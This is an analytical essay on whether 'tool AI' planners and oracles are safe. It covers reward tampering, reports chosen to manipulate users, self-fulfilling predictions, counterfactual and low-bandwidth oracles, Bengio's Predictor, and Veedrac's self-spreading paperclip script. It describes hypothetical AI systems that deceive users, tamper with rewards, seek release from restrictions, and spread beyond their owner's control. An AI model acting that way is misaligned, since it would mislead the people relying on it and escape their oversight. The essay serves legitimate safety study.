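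Karnofsky used AIXI to make the discussion more precise. In a comment under Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, he described how someone with an efficient approximation of AIXI could make it a tool. The program would compute the best policy from Hutter's equation and print it in a form people can read. It would answer questions about the policy's effects using AIXI's own probabilities, and would contain no procedure for carrying the policy out. People would examine the output and keep adjusting the program, for example by changing what it maximizes, until the policy looked safe and desirable. They would then carry out the policy by other means. After enough rounds, they might trust the system with more automation. Karnofsky thought this would be better than working out a theory of Friendliness before anyone had a working AGI, because people could learn from experiments.

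Yudkowsky replied that the main problem was in the first step. AIXI's programs have no fixed ontology, or agreed list of the kinds of things that exist. One program might represent the universe as atoms, and another as quantum fields or giant moving paperclips. The users know only that each program ends by predicting the next signal, a 1 or a 0. Hutter's equation is therefore a utility function over sense data, the stream of signals that reaches the agent. People could rewrite it to maximize any feature of that stream, but not "a quality of the external universe." A user who wants a cure for cancer has no way to specify that goal in the equation. Yudkowsky also doubted that a fixed procedure could print such a policy intelligibly.

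Karnofsky answered that he wasn't recommending AIXI, and that ordinary software seems to overcome this problem. Google Maps also works from a limited set of inputs, yet it predicts whether certain directions will get the user from one place to another in the outside world in reasonable time. Yudkowsky agreed that other systems need not share AIXI's difficulties, but concluded that people should look much harder at an equation before thinking that it does what they want. He admitted that he didn't know how to describe Karnofsky's planner formally.

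Google Maps can have an objective about roads because engineers decided in advance that its model would consist of roads and junctions, and somebody matched the lines on the map to actual streets. Yudkowsky's objection applies instead to a planner that has to invent its own way of representing the world, as a general-purpose planner probably would.

The objection, however, poses a problem for the identity argument. AIXI searches and ranks as powerfully as any mathematical agent could, but by Yudkowsky's own account nobody can give it a goal about the outside world. One reader noticed this and suggested that people who had thought such a machine incredibly unlikely should trust their methods less.

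But the limitation doesn't make AIXI safe. Yudkowsky reported that Hutter, after talking with people at SI, realized that AIXI would kill its users and seize control of its reward button. An agent that maximizes a signal has to deal with whatever in the world controls that signal, including people, so a narrow objective offers little protection once the system can act.

### How to specify a glider

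Yudkowsky illustrated the missing piece with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. Some patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid. He asked how to specify an agent with unlimited computing power that would behave as if it wanted to make gliders. The designers could not fix in advance how the agent would represent its universe. He called this an unsolved problem.

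One reader divided the problem according to what the designers know. If they know the rules of the grid, they can define gliders directly and have the AI reason about how many each of its possible outputs would produce. If they know only that the universe is a grid of this general type, they can ask for the smallest traveling patterns the rules allow, and give the AI enough observations to identify those rules. But if they know only what it is like to see a glider, they are stuck, because the AI can influence what anyone sees.

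Another reader proposed avoiding the last case by telling the AI to find out what caused certain people's experiences and then make more of that. The first reader replied with an example about hydrogen. Suppose the goal is to maximize the substance that a certain state of mind most likely refers to, and some other substance is ten times cheaper to make. The AI could create many minds in the same state that refer to the cheaper substance, and then produce that instead. The second reader suggested referring only to experiences that people had before giving the instruction, since the AI can't change their causes afterward. The exchange ended with the first reader doubting that anyone could write this down mathematically. A description of an experience, such as a brain scan, fits future experiences as well as past ones, and nobody knew how to define "unaffected by the AI's actions."

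### Objectives over a learned model

Hibbard had proposed a solution to part of this problem in a paper accepted a few weeks before Karnofsky's critique appeared. He began with a thought experiment by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, in which an agent has access to a "delusion box" that replaces its observations with any others the agent chooses. They argued that an agent seeking reward will use the box. Suppose the agent is 90 percent sure that the box exists, and that it earns an average reward of 0.8 without using it. The box gives a reward of 1 whenever it exists, so using it is worth at least 0.9. Not using it is worth at most 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.82. The agent can become surer that the box exists by exploring, which raises the expected reward from using it.

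Hibbard's remedy computes utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its past actions and observations, choosing the program that best explains them while giving shorter programs an advantage. It then applies the utility function to the internal states of that model. If the agent isn't sure which state the world is in, it averages over the possibilities. In the simplest case only one fact s matters, and the formula is:

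utility = P(s is true) × (utility if s is true) + P(s is false) × (utility if s is false)

Suppose an agent assigns a value of 1 to a factory making paperclips and 0 to it not making them, and thinks it 30 percent likely that the factory is making them. Its utility is then 0.3. A clear camera image of new paperclips might raise the probability to 90 percent and the utility to 0.9. But if the agent used the delusion box to produce the image, its record of its own actions includes that choice. Under a good model, the image is then no evidence about the factory, and the utility stays at 0.3. This is why Hibbard insisted that the utility function must depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations.

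A model-based utility function is hard to write because designers have to write it before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard's solution was to start with specifications, such as a person's name, physical description and photographs, and have the agent match them to structures in the model once it has one. In Hibbard's account, designers who know the environment completely, as in chess, can write the utility function in terms of a finished model, while no model-based utility function is possible if they know nothing about the environment. He put the physical world between these two cases, where his method should work. But a specification may match nothing in the learned model, and then the agent fails or keeps looking.

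Hibbard acknowledged that he had demonstrated the idea through examples, not a general proof. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, went further by distinguishing two kinds of tampering. An agent can tamper with the reward function, like the planner that overwrites its register, or with the information that goes into it, like the one that uses a photograph. They drew causal diagrams of an agent's situation, in which tampering can be a means to reward only if a causal path runs from one of the agent's decisions, through the tampering, to its reward. They described designs that remove the incentive for each kind of tampering, and showed that a combination can remove both incentives, however capable the agent becomes.

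These results settle a narrower question than Yudkowsky's. They show that working through a model doesn't commit a system to fooling itself, which the paperclip post had implied. They don't show how to find the right thing in a model the system built itself. Researchers were still proposing ways to do this a decade later. One proposal, *Finding Goals in the World Model*, would use a mathematical definition of agents and goals to locate human values inside an AI's world-model, then use those values to direct the AI's choices.

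### People also plan through models

A commenter on the paperclip post asked whether humans would count as agents under the author's definition. The author didn't think humans have real-world intentionality either. In the author's view, they seem to have only a blacklist of solutions they consider wrong, such as fooling themselves about their children. The commenter then asked what use the distinction was if even humans lacked real-world intentionality.

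It is hard to argue that planning through a model rules out having goals about the world, because people would then have no such goals either. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, points out that such an agent has to rely on models that fit inside that world. This is as true of a person as of a computer.

Hibbard's own example is his dogs. He can't see or hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges from this mental picture that they are reasonably happy. But he would act to avoid any delusion that kept him from knowing how they were, which shows that their happiness is still one of his motives.

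It therefore matters a great deal whether observation corrects the model during execution. Suppose a map puts the airport entrance on the wrong side of the runway. A car with motors but no sensors would follow the planned route into a fence. With sensors, the perceiver can mark the road as closed, and the solver can find another way to the real entrance. The post treated motors and sensors as a single addition that leaves the objective unchanged. That is true of the solver, which minimizes the same quantity on whatever map it receives. But the car as a whole now reaches the airport despite errors in its map, which it could not do with motors alone.

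A system can sometimes rely mostly on correction, with hardly any model. Another commenter gave the example of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that spends extra time wherever it senses dirt beneath it. As that commenter described it, the robot stores no estimate of how clean the room is, so it can't wrongly conclude that the room is clean.

The car still falls short of Hibbard with his dogs. Its perceiver updates the map whether or not this helps the car arrive, and its solver can choose only among roads, so it would never plan to wipe a dirty camera. A more general planner could include cleaning the camera among its options. If it scored plans by predicted arrivals, it might choose to clean the camera because a clear view makes arriving more likely. It would then be protecting its ability to perceive the world in order to achieve its objective, much as the post's author expected a true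 paperclip maximizer to do.

Karnofsky's planner does none of this, since its data are fixed and it stops after reporting. Its scores are about the world in roughly the way a printed weather forecast is. A forecast of sun is wrong if it rains, and a route over a collapsed bridge is bad even if it looks good on the map. A defender of the post could reply that the forecast and the map are about the world only because of the people who read them. That may be right for a program that never checks its predictions, because any correction has to come from its users.

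## Is the report chosen for what it says or for what it will cause?

If a planner never checks its predictions, its users have to catch its mistakes, and they can only do this if the report describes the plan accurately. In Karnofsky's outline, a loop picks the plan and a separate function, `report`, produces the wording. A programmer writing that function could follow either of two rules.

Under the plan rule, the program finds the plan that would score best if somebody carried it out, then describes that plan and its predicted results. Under the display rule, the program compares possible reports and shows the one whose appearance on the screen would lead to the best-scoring future. In the notation of the outline, where f predicts the outcome of action a from the data D and U scores that outcome, the rules are:

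- Plan rule: choose the action a with the highest U(f(a, D)), then report a and f(a, D).
- Display rule: choose the report r with the highest total, over all actions a, of P(a | r) × U(f(a, D)).

Here P(a | r) is the probability that the user takes action a after reading report r. Only the display rule includes this term, so it treats giving a report as an action whose consequences the program predicts and scores. Under the plan rule, the program would give the same report to a user who always follows its advice and to one who never does.

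Suppose a driver can choose between a motorway, which takes 40 minutes, and a scenic road, which takes 55. The program's objective is to minimize driving time. If it displays the true times, the driver chooses the motorway with probability 0.6, so the expected journey is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 55 = 46 minutes. If it falsely reports that the scenic road takes 90 minutes, that probability rises to 0.95 and the expected journey falls to 0.95 × 40 + 0.05 × 55 = 40.75 minutes.

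| Report | Chance that the driver takes the motorway | Expected journey in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway 40, scenic road 55 | 60% | 46 |
| Motorway 40, scenic road 90 (false) | 95% | 40.75 |
| True times, plus a list of every sharp bend on the scenic road | 80% | 43 |

The display rule selects the false report, which saves 5.25 minutes on average. Nothing in the plan rule favors that report. A program following the plan rule compares 40 minutes with 55, recommends the motorway and shows both times. It never calculates the chance that the driver will choose the other road.

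Both programs have the same objective, which requires neither ill will toward the driver nor self-interest. The driver may prefer the scenic road for its view of the sea, which nobody entered into the program. Given the true times, the driver can decide whether the view is worth 15 minutes. The display rule counts choosing the scenic road as a loss and searches for wording that prevents that choice.

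Forbidding false statements would not fix the problem. As the last row of the table shows, the program could still do better than a plain report by adding an accurate list of sharp bends, because the list deters some drivers.

Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a tool's summary to be deceptive, and he was right about a tool that follows the plan rule. His critics doubted that anyone could build a powerful planner that follows the rule.

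### Does explaining a plan require predicting the listener?

Yudkowsky's doubts began with the `report` function. He gave the example of IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, which could recommend a pawn move, but its full reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations. Similarly, a planning oracle might produce a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and people couldn't check that it would work. After a few such answers, its builders would probably ask for plans that people can understand. The program would then need a way to compare explanations, and Yudkowsky thought every obvious way would go wrong. If the program scores explanations by how good the outcome is, it may give the user a false explanation that leads to that outcome. If it scores them by how accurate the user's expectations turn out to be, it may make a prediction that comes true only because the user believed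 it.

He illustrated the second problem with an example from a reader. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program returns a report that nothing can be done and the patient will die soon, with a stated reliability of 99.999 percent. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

Another reader objected that this answer, that the disease will stay, is wrong by the program's own standard, under which the patient's death counts as getting rid of the disease. The example's author replied that the builders might have asked for an answer that is technically correct and takes few resources, and the prediction of death does come true.

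The program would choose that answer only if it scored answers by what happens after the patient reads them. Under the plan rule, the candidates are things somebody could do about the disease. One candidate might be to drive the patient to despair, and a badly written objective might rank it first. But the program would then have to report that plan and its predicted result, and a patient who read the report would see what was wrong with it.

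A commenter in the same debate argued that programmers would have to build in self-fulfilling answers deliberately, by making the system account for how giving each answer would affect whether that answer was correct. A simpler design, the commenter said, would look for the correct answer without taking those effects into account. Another commenter replied that a general-purpose predictor might account for them by default, because its own behavior is an ordinary fact about the world and it has plenty of data on it. The first commenter conceded that this depended on the algorithm. A programmer could therefore try to follow the plan rule and still get some of the display rule's behavior from the prediction function.

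A broader version of Yudkowsky's worry is that all explanation depends on how listeners will react. Teachers and manipulators both choose words for their effect on the listener's mind. In a later discussion, one participant argued roughly that no definition could therefore separate teaching from manipulation, and another disagreed.

The driver example suggests that choosing a report for its effect on what the driver believes can sometimes be separated from choosing it for its effect on what the driver does. Suppose the program picks its wording by predicting whether the driver will come away believing that the motorway takes 40 minutes and the scenic road 55. It has to model the driver to do this, but it chooses words only to give the driver accurate beliefs about the two times. The false report fails this test whichever road the driver then takes.

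This works because somebody has already decided which facts the driver needs. In a more open-ended case, a plan to free up computer storage might overwrite everyone's music. A program with no information that people value music might leave this out of its description, and it couldn't list every effect because the list would be endless. A later commenter answered that the objection depends on an AI being unable to predict which consequences matter to people. That assumption is harder to defend now that ordinary chatbots can usually predict that people would object to losing their music. But it is easier to predict what people would want to know about a familiar loss like this one than about a plan that changes the world in new ways.

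### Armstrong's argument about summaries

In *Tools versus agents* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, applied the same worry to a superintelligent tool. He imagined asking it to prevent human suffering. It might return two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases and make everybody young and immortal. An agent might carry out the first, while people using the tool would choose the second.

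Armstrong doubted that the list would be so clear. It might contain endless variations on killing or lobotomizing people, and the good plans might not appear at all. He granted that such a list would still be valuable, because the users could adjust the tool and ask again. But they would have to understand the entries first. An efficient plan would probably consist of steps such as funding a certain laboratory, emailing a certain politician or typing a long sequence of commands. Users would depend on the summary to learn that these steps would lead to everyone's death.

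The tool therefore needs criteria for a good summary. The summary should be reasonably accurate, should not bury the reader in detail, and should not be designed to seduce people into accepting the plan. Armstrong called the ability to summarize "nearly the entirety of the problem." If the criterion is that people in the future would agree that the summary was good, the tool could describe a plan to kill all humans as a plan to cure them. It could also propose turning itself into an agent that rewires human minds until they agree. If the designers instead define a good summary without referring to human reactions, they may leave out something important, such as people's autonomy, which the tool could then sacrifice. Armstrong concluded that the summary criteria play the same role for a tool as a friendly utility function does for an agent.

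He also thought people couldn't solve this by making the summary another task for the tool. The tool could show them several summaries, but they couldn't judge which was best without understanding the plan. They could train it on toy problems and do spot checks, but neither would guarantee accurate summaries of plans that affect the whole future of humanity.

The plan to rewire people's minds would be chosen only under a display rule that scores a summary by how people will later react to it. Another of Armstrong's examples depends on what the prediction function assumes. He argued that a tool couldn't propose a plan that begins by killing people one after another, since people would notice after a murder or two and stop, so only plans that people couldn't or wouldn't stop would reach the list. This follows if the program predicts how people will respond as they carry out the plan. If it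 instead scores each plan as though somebody completes every step, the murderous plan can reach the top of the list, where users can recognize and reject it.

Armstrong's point about what to include is harder to answer, because it applies to the plan rule too. A program that follows the plan rule reports a and f(a, D), but for an ambitious plan f(a, D) describes an entire future, so somebody still has to decide which parts the user sees. A bad decision would make the report misleading even if the program takes no account of how people will react. But the report would mislead by accident, and its omissions would not favor the plan's acceptance unless something in the program selected them for that. Armstrong concluded that the tool was only slightly safer than an agent.

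### Separating the answer from its presentation

Several commenters thought the critics had changed the task without saying so. One, commenting on *Tools versus agents*, said that a tool's job is only to report correctly which plans give the highest values of P, the quantity the user wants to maximize. It doesn't try to produce output that maximizes P. Another commenter replied that this depends on P. If P includes how people respond to seeing the plan, then producing the plan becomes an action with consequences. Leaving those responses out of P avoids the problem but may make it harder to specify what makes a plan good.

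They tested this on a request for advice about building a sturdy bridge. In Armstrong's version, as one of them understood it, the tool picks a list of plans, taking into account that its operators will read the list, and predicts that a sturdy bridge will result if they select one of the plans.

A planner can clearly make some predictions about people legitimately. Suppose the sturdiest design is so hard for the local builders that they have a 50 percent chance of completing it, compared with 90 percent for a plainer one. A planner that ignored this would give bad advice. It still follows the plan rule if it scores each design by what would happen if these builders attempted it. It stops following the rule only when it also predicts which design they will choose after reading the list, and shapes the list to influence that choice.

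The second commenter noticed that anticipating the operators' choice could also have a benefit. A tool that expected them to refuse a plan to kill everybody wouldn't propose it, because the plan wouldn't be effective. But the same prediction would lead the tool to favor a disguised version that the operators would accept.

Elsewhere in the debate, a commenter applied this distinction to AIXI and called it an agent even if its only output is a monitor, because it chooses what to display by how well that serves its goals. On this view, a program that found the best action and then displayed it, without choosing the display to serve a goal, would be a tool.

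### How training can reward self-fulfilling answers

Programmers who train a question-answering system usually don't write a rule for selecting answers, but instead reward some answers more than others. Causal diagrams, which Everitt and colleagues used to study reward tampering, help show whether an answer can get a higher reward by changing the world. This is possible only if a path of arrows leads from the answer, through the world, to the reward.

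In ordinary supervised learning, trainers give a system questions along with correct answers that they collected independently. The system's answer to a picture of a cat can't change the label, so it can't affect the system's reward by changing the world. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* notes that people sometimes call this arrangement tool AI. Once in use, such a system keeps answering as if its answers had no effect on the truth, even when they do.

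The missing path appears if the trainers wait to see what happens before scoring an answer. Suppose a system predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week. If enough people trust the prediction, they may drive the company into bankruptcy, and the system gets full reward for being accurate. This can happen even if nobody programs the display rule, as long as the system is rewarded for correct predictions about events that its predictions influence.

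A diagram's conclusions depend on whether its arrows are correct, and they apply to a system that maximizes its reward. After training, many systems no longer receive any reward. The paper calls the reward in such cases "a kind of fiction" that is still useful for predicting behavior. It also notes that the diagrams show little about mistakes made by imperfect reasoners or about inputs designed to confuse a system. Removing a path therefore shows only that a reward maximizer would gain nothing by manipulating people. A trained network might still manipulate them for other reasons, such as having learned the habit from its data.

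### Scoring answers that nobody reads

One reader in the 2012 debate suggested that an oracle calculate what would happen if it printed a blank page, then add a warning whenever people's reactions to the real answer were likely to make the prediction inaccurate. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) turned a similar idea into a way of rewarding an oracle, and they called the resulting system a counterfactual oracle.

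Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed the worst about the oracle. It may be arbitrarily intelligent, and at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it, which would earn it the maximum reward. In their design, a random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome, compares it with the answer and gives the oracle its reward. The rest of the time, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before anyone reads what it wrote. If o is the oracle's answer and F the true value of the thing people asked about, one version of the reward is:

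reward = I × −(F − o)²

I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it. The average squared error is smallest when the oracle's answer, o, equals the expected value of F, so the oracle does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer. Manipulating readers earns the oracle nothing, because answers that people read don't count toward its reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit is 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the predicted figure. If a company would earn 6 when nobody sees a prediction, and the oracle publicly predicts 6, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the prediction is too low by 1.8. An oracle that maximized its accuracy on predictions people read would announce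 10.5, which would be exactly right because publishing it would raise the company's profit by 75 percent, to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

The counterfactual oracle learns to predict 6. In the experiment, its error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on answers that people read. Users get a forecast that wasn't chosen to make itself come true, but they have to work out for themselves how publishing it will change the result.

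The design assumes that the oracle maximizes only the reward for the current question and can't tamper with the automatic scoring. It also requires questions that the scoring system can check. If users ask whether a medical treatment will work, somebody must test the treatment when the answer stays hidden. This is a serious limitation for a planner, because a hidden plan can't be tested just by waiting, as a share price forecast can. Somebody or something must carry it out, and Karnofsky wanted to leave that step to people who had read the plan first.

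The separation can also fail if people ask a second oracle the same question whenever the first one's answer is hidden. The first oracle might then predict a future in which people have read the second oracle's answer, instead of a world without oracles.

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) proposed hiding the answer from people in the planner's model instead of in the real world. His oracle learns how the real world works and uses this to build an imaginary world where people always see a blank screen. It chooses the answer that best predicts events in the imaginary world and displays it in the real one. He pointed out that this suits questions about future risks, because people usually want a warning to be self-negating. A useful warning describes the disaster that would happen if nobody received it, so that people can prevent that disaster.

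Holtman's version doesn't need to hide real answers, but this makes learning harder. The oracle has to predict how people behave when they see a blank screen, and its records may contain no such cases. The earlier design would supply some because it hid answers at random. Alternatively, the oracle could learn from occasions when people read answers to unrelated questions, which told them as little about the current question as a blank screen would. If the learning system models the blank-screen world incorrectly, the forecasts will be wrong too. A second oracle causes the same trouble as before. Holtman remarked more generally that after removing one unwanted incentive, he would soon notice remaining indirect incentives and failures that were less likely.

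### Limiting or contesting the answer

For questions that don't fit this scheme, Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe, such as yes and no. Its reward can depend on what happens after people read the answer, so, as under the display rule, it has an incentive to influence them. The designers rely on the list being too short to contain anything that would get the oracle released.

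The worst questions for such an oracle are those where naming a possibility makes it likely. For example, an oracle that picks next week's best-performing share may cause investors to buy that share. Splitting a long answer between oracles can also defeat the protection. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to five bits, which allows 32 answers, but want to choose among 1,024 possibilities, which takes ten bits. They could ask two oracles for five bits each. But if they can't check the first half before receiving the second, each oracle could contribute half of a dangerous ten-bit message.

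Neither method can check some answers in time. To find out which climate policy would leave the planet healthiest in 100 years, people would have to follow one and wait. A proposal called debate has two systems recommend different policies and criticize each other's arguments, then rewards whichever system convinces the user. This rewards persuasion directly, in the hope that each system will expose the other's tricks. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* describes debate as a powerful way to find holes in an answer, but notes that the winner may still be wrong.

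### Scientist AI

Another approach is to train a predictor without ever scoring the effects of its answers. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop deep learning, and his colleagues proposed such a system, called Scientist AI. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), one component forms theories about the world and another uses them to answer questions. *AI and World Models* (2026) says the answers list several possibilities with a probability for each, and notes that the proposal doesn't define the scope of the world-model. The model may therefore cover people's social and mental lives, in which case the system could predict how people will react to its answers.

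Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, want their Predictor to be able to forecast the effects of its own answers, but its training must never reward it for those effects. The training data stay fixed, and the goal is to match the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from those data and a broad set of starting assumptions. The developers may not use the results of released answers to adjust the Predictor, or even to choose between saved versions of it, but they may record those results as data for a later training run.

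The data also need unusual preparation, because a system trained to imitate human writing may pick up human goals and habits of persuasion. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company stating that its product is safe. The data record only that the company said so on a certain date, and the Predictor must estimate separately whether the product is safe.

If somebody asks this Predictor how long the scenic road takes, it should answer 55 minutes. If they ask what the driver would do after seeing a false time of 90 minutes, it should answer that the driver has a 95 percent chance of taking the motorway. It can predict how well this lie would work, but its training gives it no reason to tell the lie.

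*AI Safety* concludes that the design removes the Predictor's incentives to manipulate people or conceal information. Bengio and colleagues prove something more limited. They consider harms that would require the Predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, or by a very large amount. They then show that, under certain conditions:

probability of getting a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

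Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any one level of performance on the training objective, counting only randomly initialized Predictors. C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

These numbers are only illustrative, and the strength of the guarantee depends on the real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because few Predictors would happen to make the right pattern of errors, and that C is small because training never rewards the pattern's effects. Both arguments are partly informal. The paper lists requirements for preparing the data but no finished algorithm, and it does not assume that developers can start from an existing language model. The theorem does not cover misuse, honest mistakes, or cases where the data are too poor to reveal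 a hazard. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network might hold beliefs it can't express in language, but argue that dangerous errors would still be rare.

Even an honest Predictor can't always determine what to display. Suppose a company's lenders will pull out if they read that its chance of bankruptcy is above 50 percent. The chance is 90 percent if they pull out and 5 percent if they don't. Either a 5 percent or a 90 percent forecast would be accurate once published. In other cases no forecast is accurate. Suppose drivers avoid a motorway whenever its forecast risk of a jam is above 50 percent, and the risk is 10 percent when they avoid it and 80 percent when they don't. The best available forecast is then 50 percent, which is 30 points too low.

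Bengio and colleagues give these decisions to a separate program, the Scaffold, which chooses among consistent forecasts by explicit, inspectable criteria. It also uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the probability of specified harms, compared with withholding it, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. So the Scaffold chooses what to display partly for its effects, but it uses criteria written by people rather than produced by training.

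A less careful programmer could write a Scaffold that queries the Predictor for the driver's response to every possible report, then displays the report that leads to the shortest expected journey. It would display the false time of 90 minutes, even though all the Predictor's answers were honest. Bengio and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover this case, and they accept that a system built around a Predictor may be an agent even if the Predictor is not.

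## Can a plan be dangerous if the planner wants nothing?

Even if a planner wants nothing and describes its best plan honestly, carrying out that plan may harm people. Several critics of tool AI have argued from this possibility, since it lets them maintain that planners can be dangerous without having to show that planners have goals.

Armstrong made an early version of the argument in *Tools versus agents*. He imagined a superintelligent tool that ranks plans that draw on every resource its users have. The tool is one of those resources, and almost any goal is easier to reach with a superintelligent AI working on it. Plans to free the tool from its restrictions, or to build a new AI devoted to the goal, would therefore rank near the top. Even if the designers ruled these out, most plans would work better with the tool supervising them, so the ranking would favor plans that keep people coming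 back for advice. "The AI may have no preferences," Armstrong wrote, "but its plans will have preferences" about how people use the AI in future.

A plan is a list of steps and can't prefer anything. But plans that give the AI a larger role reach their targets more often, so a search for plans that reach their targets will tend to return those that give it a larger role. In the same way, a route planner may keep sending drivers over toll roads because they are fast, even though it has no preference for toll roads.

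### Yudkowsky's conversations with Ngo

The AI researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in a series of online conversations in September 2021. Ngo, the more optimistic of the two, thought it plausible that people could build systems that understand the world much better than humans do but are much less inclined to pursue goals in it.

Yudkowsky replied that Ngo should look past the details of how a system plans, because "it is the search itself that is dangerous when it's a strong enough search." He traced this view to his unpublished story about time travel in a universe where history must be consistent. A loop in time could exist only if events led the traveler to go back and cause those same events. In the story, the people who built the time machine died, because if they had lived they would have stopped the traveler from leaving. No mind chose their deaths, which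 were part of a history that met the condition.

Yudkowsky later asked people to picture a paperclip maximizer as a broken time machine whose outputs do lead to more paperclips. If killing the programmers would lead to more paperclips, that is a fact about the world, and anything that reliably finds paperclip-producing outputs may find one that kills them. "The danger is in the territory itself," he wrote, rather than in anybody's map of it.

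Ngo asked about a system that only writes its plans down for people to look at, which is close to Karnofsky's tool. Yudkowsky asked how the system would select those plans, and why it should matter that its output passed through people on the way to a laboratory. If a superintelligence designs molecular machines, he saw no obvious gain in safety from having a person retype its DNA sequences into an email. He is right about a person who only retypes the sequences, but his argument doesn't settle what happens when the person understands the design and can reject it.

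Ngo then proposed a purer case, a planner that takes a description of a situation, possibly an imaginary one, and returns a plan that would work there. He thought this differed from an agent that tries to achieve goals in the situation it is actually in. Yudkowsky agreed that the design made sense and said it might be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous," but he doubted that ordinary training would produce it. He added that anyone could give the planner a description of the real world, which would make it as dangerous as the agent "without it having acquired some difference of psychological agency or 'caring' or whatever."

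Nate Soares, the moderator, said some readers would still see a difference between describing a plan and executing it. Yudkowsky accepted the difference but answered that one extra command from outside would turn the planner into "a Big Scary Thing."

Yudkowsky also thought the danger depends on "how hard the agent has to work to come up with the plan." He said he could easily write a safe planner himself, a one-line program that prints an instruction telling Ngo to save the world. Because it does no searching, this program is both safe and useless. In his view, a system that finds a plan people couldn't find has to understand many complicated things and steer accurately through them, which is very dangerous if it is steering somewhere other than where people hoped. He was less worried about formal mathematics. He thought a superhuman theorem prover without agency would probably be a lot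 easier to build, and said he would pursue that at once if a proof alone could save the world.

In his notes on the conversations, Soares summed up one of Yudkowsky's points as "The consequentialism is in the plan, not the cognition." Consequentialism here means selecting things for their consequences. Soares imagined a plan for founding a company that would make its founder rich almost every time somebody tried it. The plan would have to handle competitors that nobody can name in advance, so it would include methods for spotting them, finding their weak points and applying pressure there. Soares thought this plan would be frightening regardless of what had produced it.

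His example also shows how someone can pursue a goal using a plan from a planner that pursues nothing. A founder who follows the instructions will try again after a failure and change course when a rival gets in the way, even if the machine that printed the instructions has been off for a year.

### Why successful plans may be the dangerous ones

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Rob Bensinger asks readers to imagine drawing a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write, with the odds depending on each plan's length. They know only that the plan would achieve something far beyond present human ability, such as a fast-running copy of a human brain in software. Bensinger thinks that executing this plan would very probably kill everyone.

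One of his reasons is that plans for nearly any hard goal are more likely to succeed if they gather resources and remove threats, which researchers call instrumental convergence. A plan could put the food, water and air that people need to other uses, and people might themselves be a threat to the plan because they could interfere. Another reason is that inventing something so difficult usually requires knowledge and technology that would make many other dangerous things possible.

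To illustrate the selection with invented numbers, suppose a planner considers 1,000 plans for reaching a difficult target. Of these, 200 involve taking control of resources that other people need, which makes the target easier to reach.

| Kind of plan | Plans considered | Plans that reach the target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes control of resources that others need | 200 | 40 | 20% |
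| Leaves those resources alone | 800 | 10 | 1.25% |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

Plans that take the resources are 20 percent of all plans but 80 percent of the successful ones. The planner has no rule in favor of taking resources. It checks only whether each plan reaches the target. The same result follows from multiplying odds:

odds among successful plans = odds among all plans × ratio of success rates

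Here the odds among all plans are 200 to 800, or 1 to 4. The ratio of success rates is 20 to 1.25, or 16. Multiplying 1/4 by 16 gives 4, so the odds among successful plans are 4 to 1.

Both factors matter. If the target were so easy that 90 percent of each kind of plan reached it, 180 successful plans would take resources and 720 wouldn't. The share that take resources would stay at 20 percent, so selecting for success would add no danger. The argument therefore applies to hard tasks and gives no reason to worry about easy ones, such as giving directions to the airport. Bensinger gives reasons to expect a high ratio for hard tasks but doesn't measure it.

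### A text predictor and some paperclips

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 essay by the LessWrong writer Veedrac, describes a hypothetical system that wants nothing and still produces a dangerous plan. The system is a language model, a program trained to predict text. It has better intuition than any person who has ever lived, but each run amounts to only about ten seconds of human thought, and it remembers nothing afterward. It doesn't know where it is running and has no preference for affecting the real world over a fictional one.

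The model's owner needs a lot of paperclips by the next day and asks for the best way to get them. The model recommends buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, the model replies with a short computer script. The script prompts the model for ways to get paperclips. For each idea, it prompts the model in a separate run to write code to carry it out, then runs whatever code the model returns.

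Veedrac explains the script without attributing a hidden motive to the model. The model only had to recognize that language models can write simple programs and that trying many ideas at once is an effective way to get paperclips. The owner reads the script, works out what it does and decides not to run it, because the resulting code might send thousands of emails or place a dozen orders, and follows the earlier advice instead.

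In a second ending, the owner runs the script. Veedrac grants that it might crash, or merely order too many paperclips. But one run of the model might identify poor coordination among the programs and suggest telling later ones how much time is left. To do this, a program has to rebuild the script that launched it, and the new version can be improved further. The programs spread across the owner's other computers using a command that somebody had typed earlier. One group starts storing its results in a database, becomes much better organized than the rest and shuts the others down. The programs now work together as an agent that ruthlessly maximizes paperclips, although the model they all consult is no smarter than before and still wants nothing.

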